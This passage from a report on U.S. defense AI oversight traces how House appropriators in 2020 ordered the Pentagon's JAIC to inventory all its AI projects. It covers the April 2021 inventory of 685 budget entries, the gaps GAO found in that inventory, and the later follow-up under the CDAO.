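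Before the order, the best public count was Cornillie's rough keyword search, and the Pentagon did not have a good count either. On 1 July 2020, a week before the subcommittee approved its draft bill, the department's inspector general reported that the JAIC needed a process to establish a baseline of AI projects, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants an inventory of all AI projects at the Pentagon* (2020). The chief information officer replied that the military services already had to report their AI projects through a budget process. The timing suggests that the inspector general's report prompted the order, but the committee did not cite the report in the order.

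### Coordinator as well as builder

The order required the JAIC to know about other offices' projects as well as its own. Coordination had been part of the center's job since 2018, but the committee now wanted a specific product by a set date.

The center was already moving in this direction. In 2020 it announced a reorganization called "JAIC 2.0", under which it would spend more of its effort helping other parts of the military develop AI. To do that, it would need to know what they were building. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, by then its director, said in November that the center would still build some products but could do more good in "the enablement space", C4ISRNET reported.

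The committee did not give the JAIC any new power to do this work. The director could ask the services for information, but the order did not let him stop a duplicate project or move its money. The budget authority that RAND had suggested might have let him do so. The armed services committees mainly strengthened the JAIC's ability to build AI systems. In the FY2021 NDAA, they had the Pentagon give the JAIC's director authority to sign contracts, with a limit of $75 million on new ones through FY2025.

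The order also carried no penalty, although the committee had withheld money to get a report on the JEDI cloud system. The committee did not ask for updates either. In the same committee report, it demanded quarterly briefings on the Pentagon's spending on 5G wireless technology, where it was also unhappy with the lack of detail.

In its other passage on AI in that part of the report, the committee encouraged but did not require the Secretary of Defense, not the JAIC, to seek more partnerships like one with Singapore on using AI in disaster relief, including in the Middle East.

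### What the negotiators changed

House and Senate negotiators kept the inventory order but revised it in the joint explanatory statement, Congress' *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2021* (2020). They doubled the deadline to 120 days and dropped the word "significant", so the JAIC had to list all AI activities. They also asked it to report current as well as future funding.

Dropping "significant" meant the JAIC did not have to decide which projects mattered, but it made the search much larger. The negotiators did not explain either change or say which chamber had wanted it.

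The negotiators were more positive about AI than the House committee had been. They said they supported the Pentagon's AI activities, while the committee had written that the Pentagon "believes" AI shows great promise. They repeated the committee's concern about coordination almost word for word.

The inventory order seems to have mattered to the negotiators. The House committee's comments on defense-wide research covered sixteen subjects, and the negotiators restated only two, AI coordination and small mobile nuclear reactors, in the corresponding part of their statement. They could have let the order stand as written, as they did with the encouragement about Singapore.

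Counted from the President's signature on 27 December 2020, the House's original deadline would have been 25 February 2021, and the new one was 26 April.

### What the JAIC delivered

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that in January 2021 the JAIC started work on a new way of identifying AI projects, and that it delivered the inventory in April. GAO did not give the exact day, so the inventory may have been on time or up to four days late. The JAIC would probably have missed the House's 60-day deadline.

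The inventory had 685 entries. Only 135 of them, about a fifth, had also appeared in the Pentagon's FY2021 information technology budget submission. The existing reporting process had evidently missed most of the AI work, partly because the rules for that submission exempted many programs embedded in weapon systems. This weakens the chief information officer's answer to the inspector general.

The breakdown by service comes from a different report with the same main title, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* on AI for weapons:

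| Part of the Pentagon | Research entries | Procurement entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other offices and commands | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

About 88% of the entries were in research accounts, so most of the unclassified AI work the JAIC found was still in development. The Army had nearly three times as many entries as the Air Force and Space Force combined, but it did not necessarily spend more. Each entry was a budget account that included some AI work, which could be anything from a small experiment to a large program.

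### How complete was it?

The JAIC told Congress that the inventory was incomplete. Comparing the order with GAO's description of the result shows how much was missing:

| What Congress ordered | What the April 2021 inventory contained |
|---|---|
| All AI activities | Research and procurement only, and nothing classified |
| Appropriation, project and line number | Entries based on projects and budget lines |
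| Current and future funding | No cost for the AI work in each project, and no overall total |
| University and industry partners | Incomplete, with improvements planned for a second phase |
| Planned recipients | Incomplete, with improvements planned for a second phase |

The JAIC left out classified activities and operation and maintenance (O&M) activities because their budget documents were not yet machine-readable. Officials could not estimate how many projects this excluded.

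GAO put the JAIC's FY2021 budget at $278.2 million, about half of it outside the research line. That half was probably O&M, and if so, it was missing from the inventory that the JAIC's own staff had compiled.

The lack of cost figures was a more serious problem for appropriators. AI does not have its own line in the Pentagon's budget, and the documents for a larger program usually do not list the cost of its AI separately and often do not explain what the AI is for. Cornillie had faced the same obstacle from outside the government. The JAIC had compiled the inventory largely from documents that the Pentagon was already sending to Congress, so it could organize the information in them but add little to it.

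The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in FY2022, up from $841 million in FY2021, but a JAIC official told GAO that neither published total covered all of the department's AI investments.

The people reporting the projects also disagreed about what counted as AI. GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI or method for tracking it. The JAIC tried to address this by sorting projects into three categories that a national commission on AI had recommended: "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling". The Pentagon considers the exact definitions and most details of the JAIC's method sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how the JAIC decided what to include.

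Despite these limits, a committee that wanted to know which Navy budget lines included AI could now start from a list of 215 and ask about each one. But the inventory could not show whether the Navy was spending too much, or whether two projects were duplicates. The order was probably meant mainly to find such overlaps, but the JAIC said it had been unable to identify relationships between projects, or projects that addressed similar problems.

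### The plan for a second phase

The JAIC planned to fill the gaps with a database called the AI Inventory Portfolio Analytics Tool, which would run on Advana, a data system managed by the Pentagon comptroller's office. The services could use the tool to manage their own AI projects. The JAIC expected to meet the rest of Congress's requirements by August 2022, about sixteen months after the deadline, and to keep improving the tool over two to three years. It also wanted to produce an estimate of AI spending every year, although Congress had asked for only one inventory.

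GAO had more doubts about the planning than about the goal. The contractors' schedule, issued in October 2021, listed delivery dates but not the time needed for each task, and it ended with the second phase that December. The JAIC official in charge of the inventory also warned that Congress might get incomplete information from the second phase. GAO recommended a plan covering all the remaining requirements and milestones, and the Pentagon agreed.

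The House Armed Services Committee requested GAO's review of the inventory process, and the request for its weapons review came in a Senate report on the FY2021 authorization bill. Because neither request came from the appropriators, the reviews are poor evidence of how closely the subcommittee followed up on its own order.

### FY2022: no new order found

The committee published its next report in July 2021, about three months after receiving the inventory. No heading in the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2022* (2021) names the JAIC or AI, so any instruction to the center would have to be under another subject. In the one passage on AI that was found, the committee encouraged the Secretary of Defense to evaluate whether AI, combined with publicly available intelligence, could help trace where the Pentagon's software and hardware came from. It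 hoped this might eventually give small businesses a cheaper way to obtain supply-chain certifications.

The committee may have been satisfied with the inventory, or willing to wait for the second phase. It may also have pressed the JAIC in private. In the same report, it did use funding to get information about another program, blocking $23.4 million for commercial satellite communications until the Air Force sent a detailed spending plan.

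### The inventory under the CDAO

The CDAO inherited the unfinished inventory in 2022 and promised GAO a plan for it by the end of that year. The Pentagon produced the plan only after an October 2023 executive order on AI, when the White House budget office asked how it would track its AI investments. GAO accepted the plan and closed its recommendation, but its status page mentions neither a fuller inventory nor a spending total. The CDAO also issued common AI terminology in September 2023, which should make future counts more consistent. The coordination problem behind the original order was still partly unresolved in August 2025 because the CDAO had not published a promised directive on which parts of the department were responsible for what. That month, the Pentagon reorganized the CDAO and ordered changes to its charter. GAO's status page has no entries from 2026, and it is unclear whether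 the CDAO still sends Congress an inventory.
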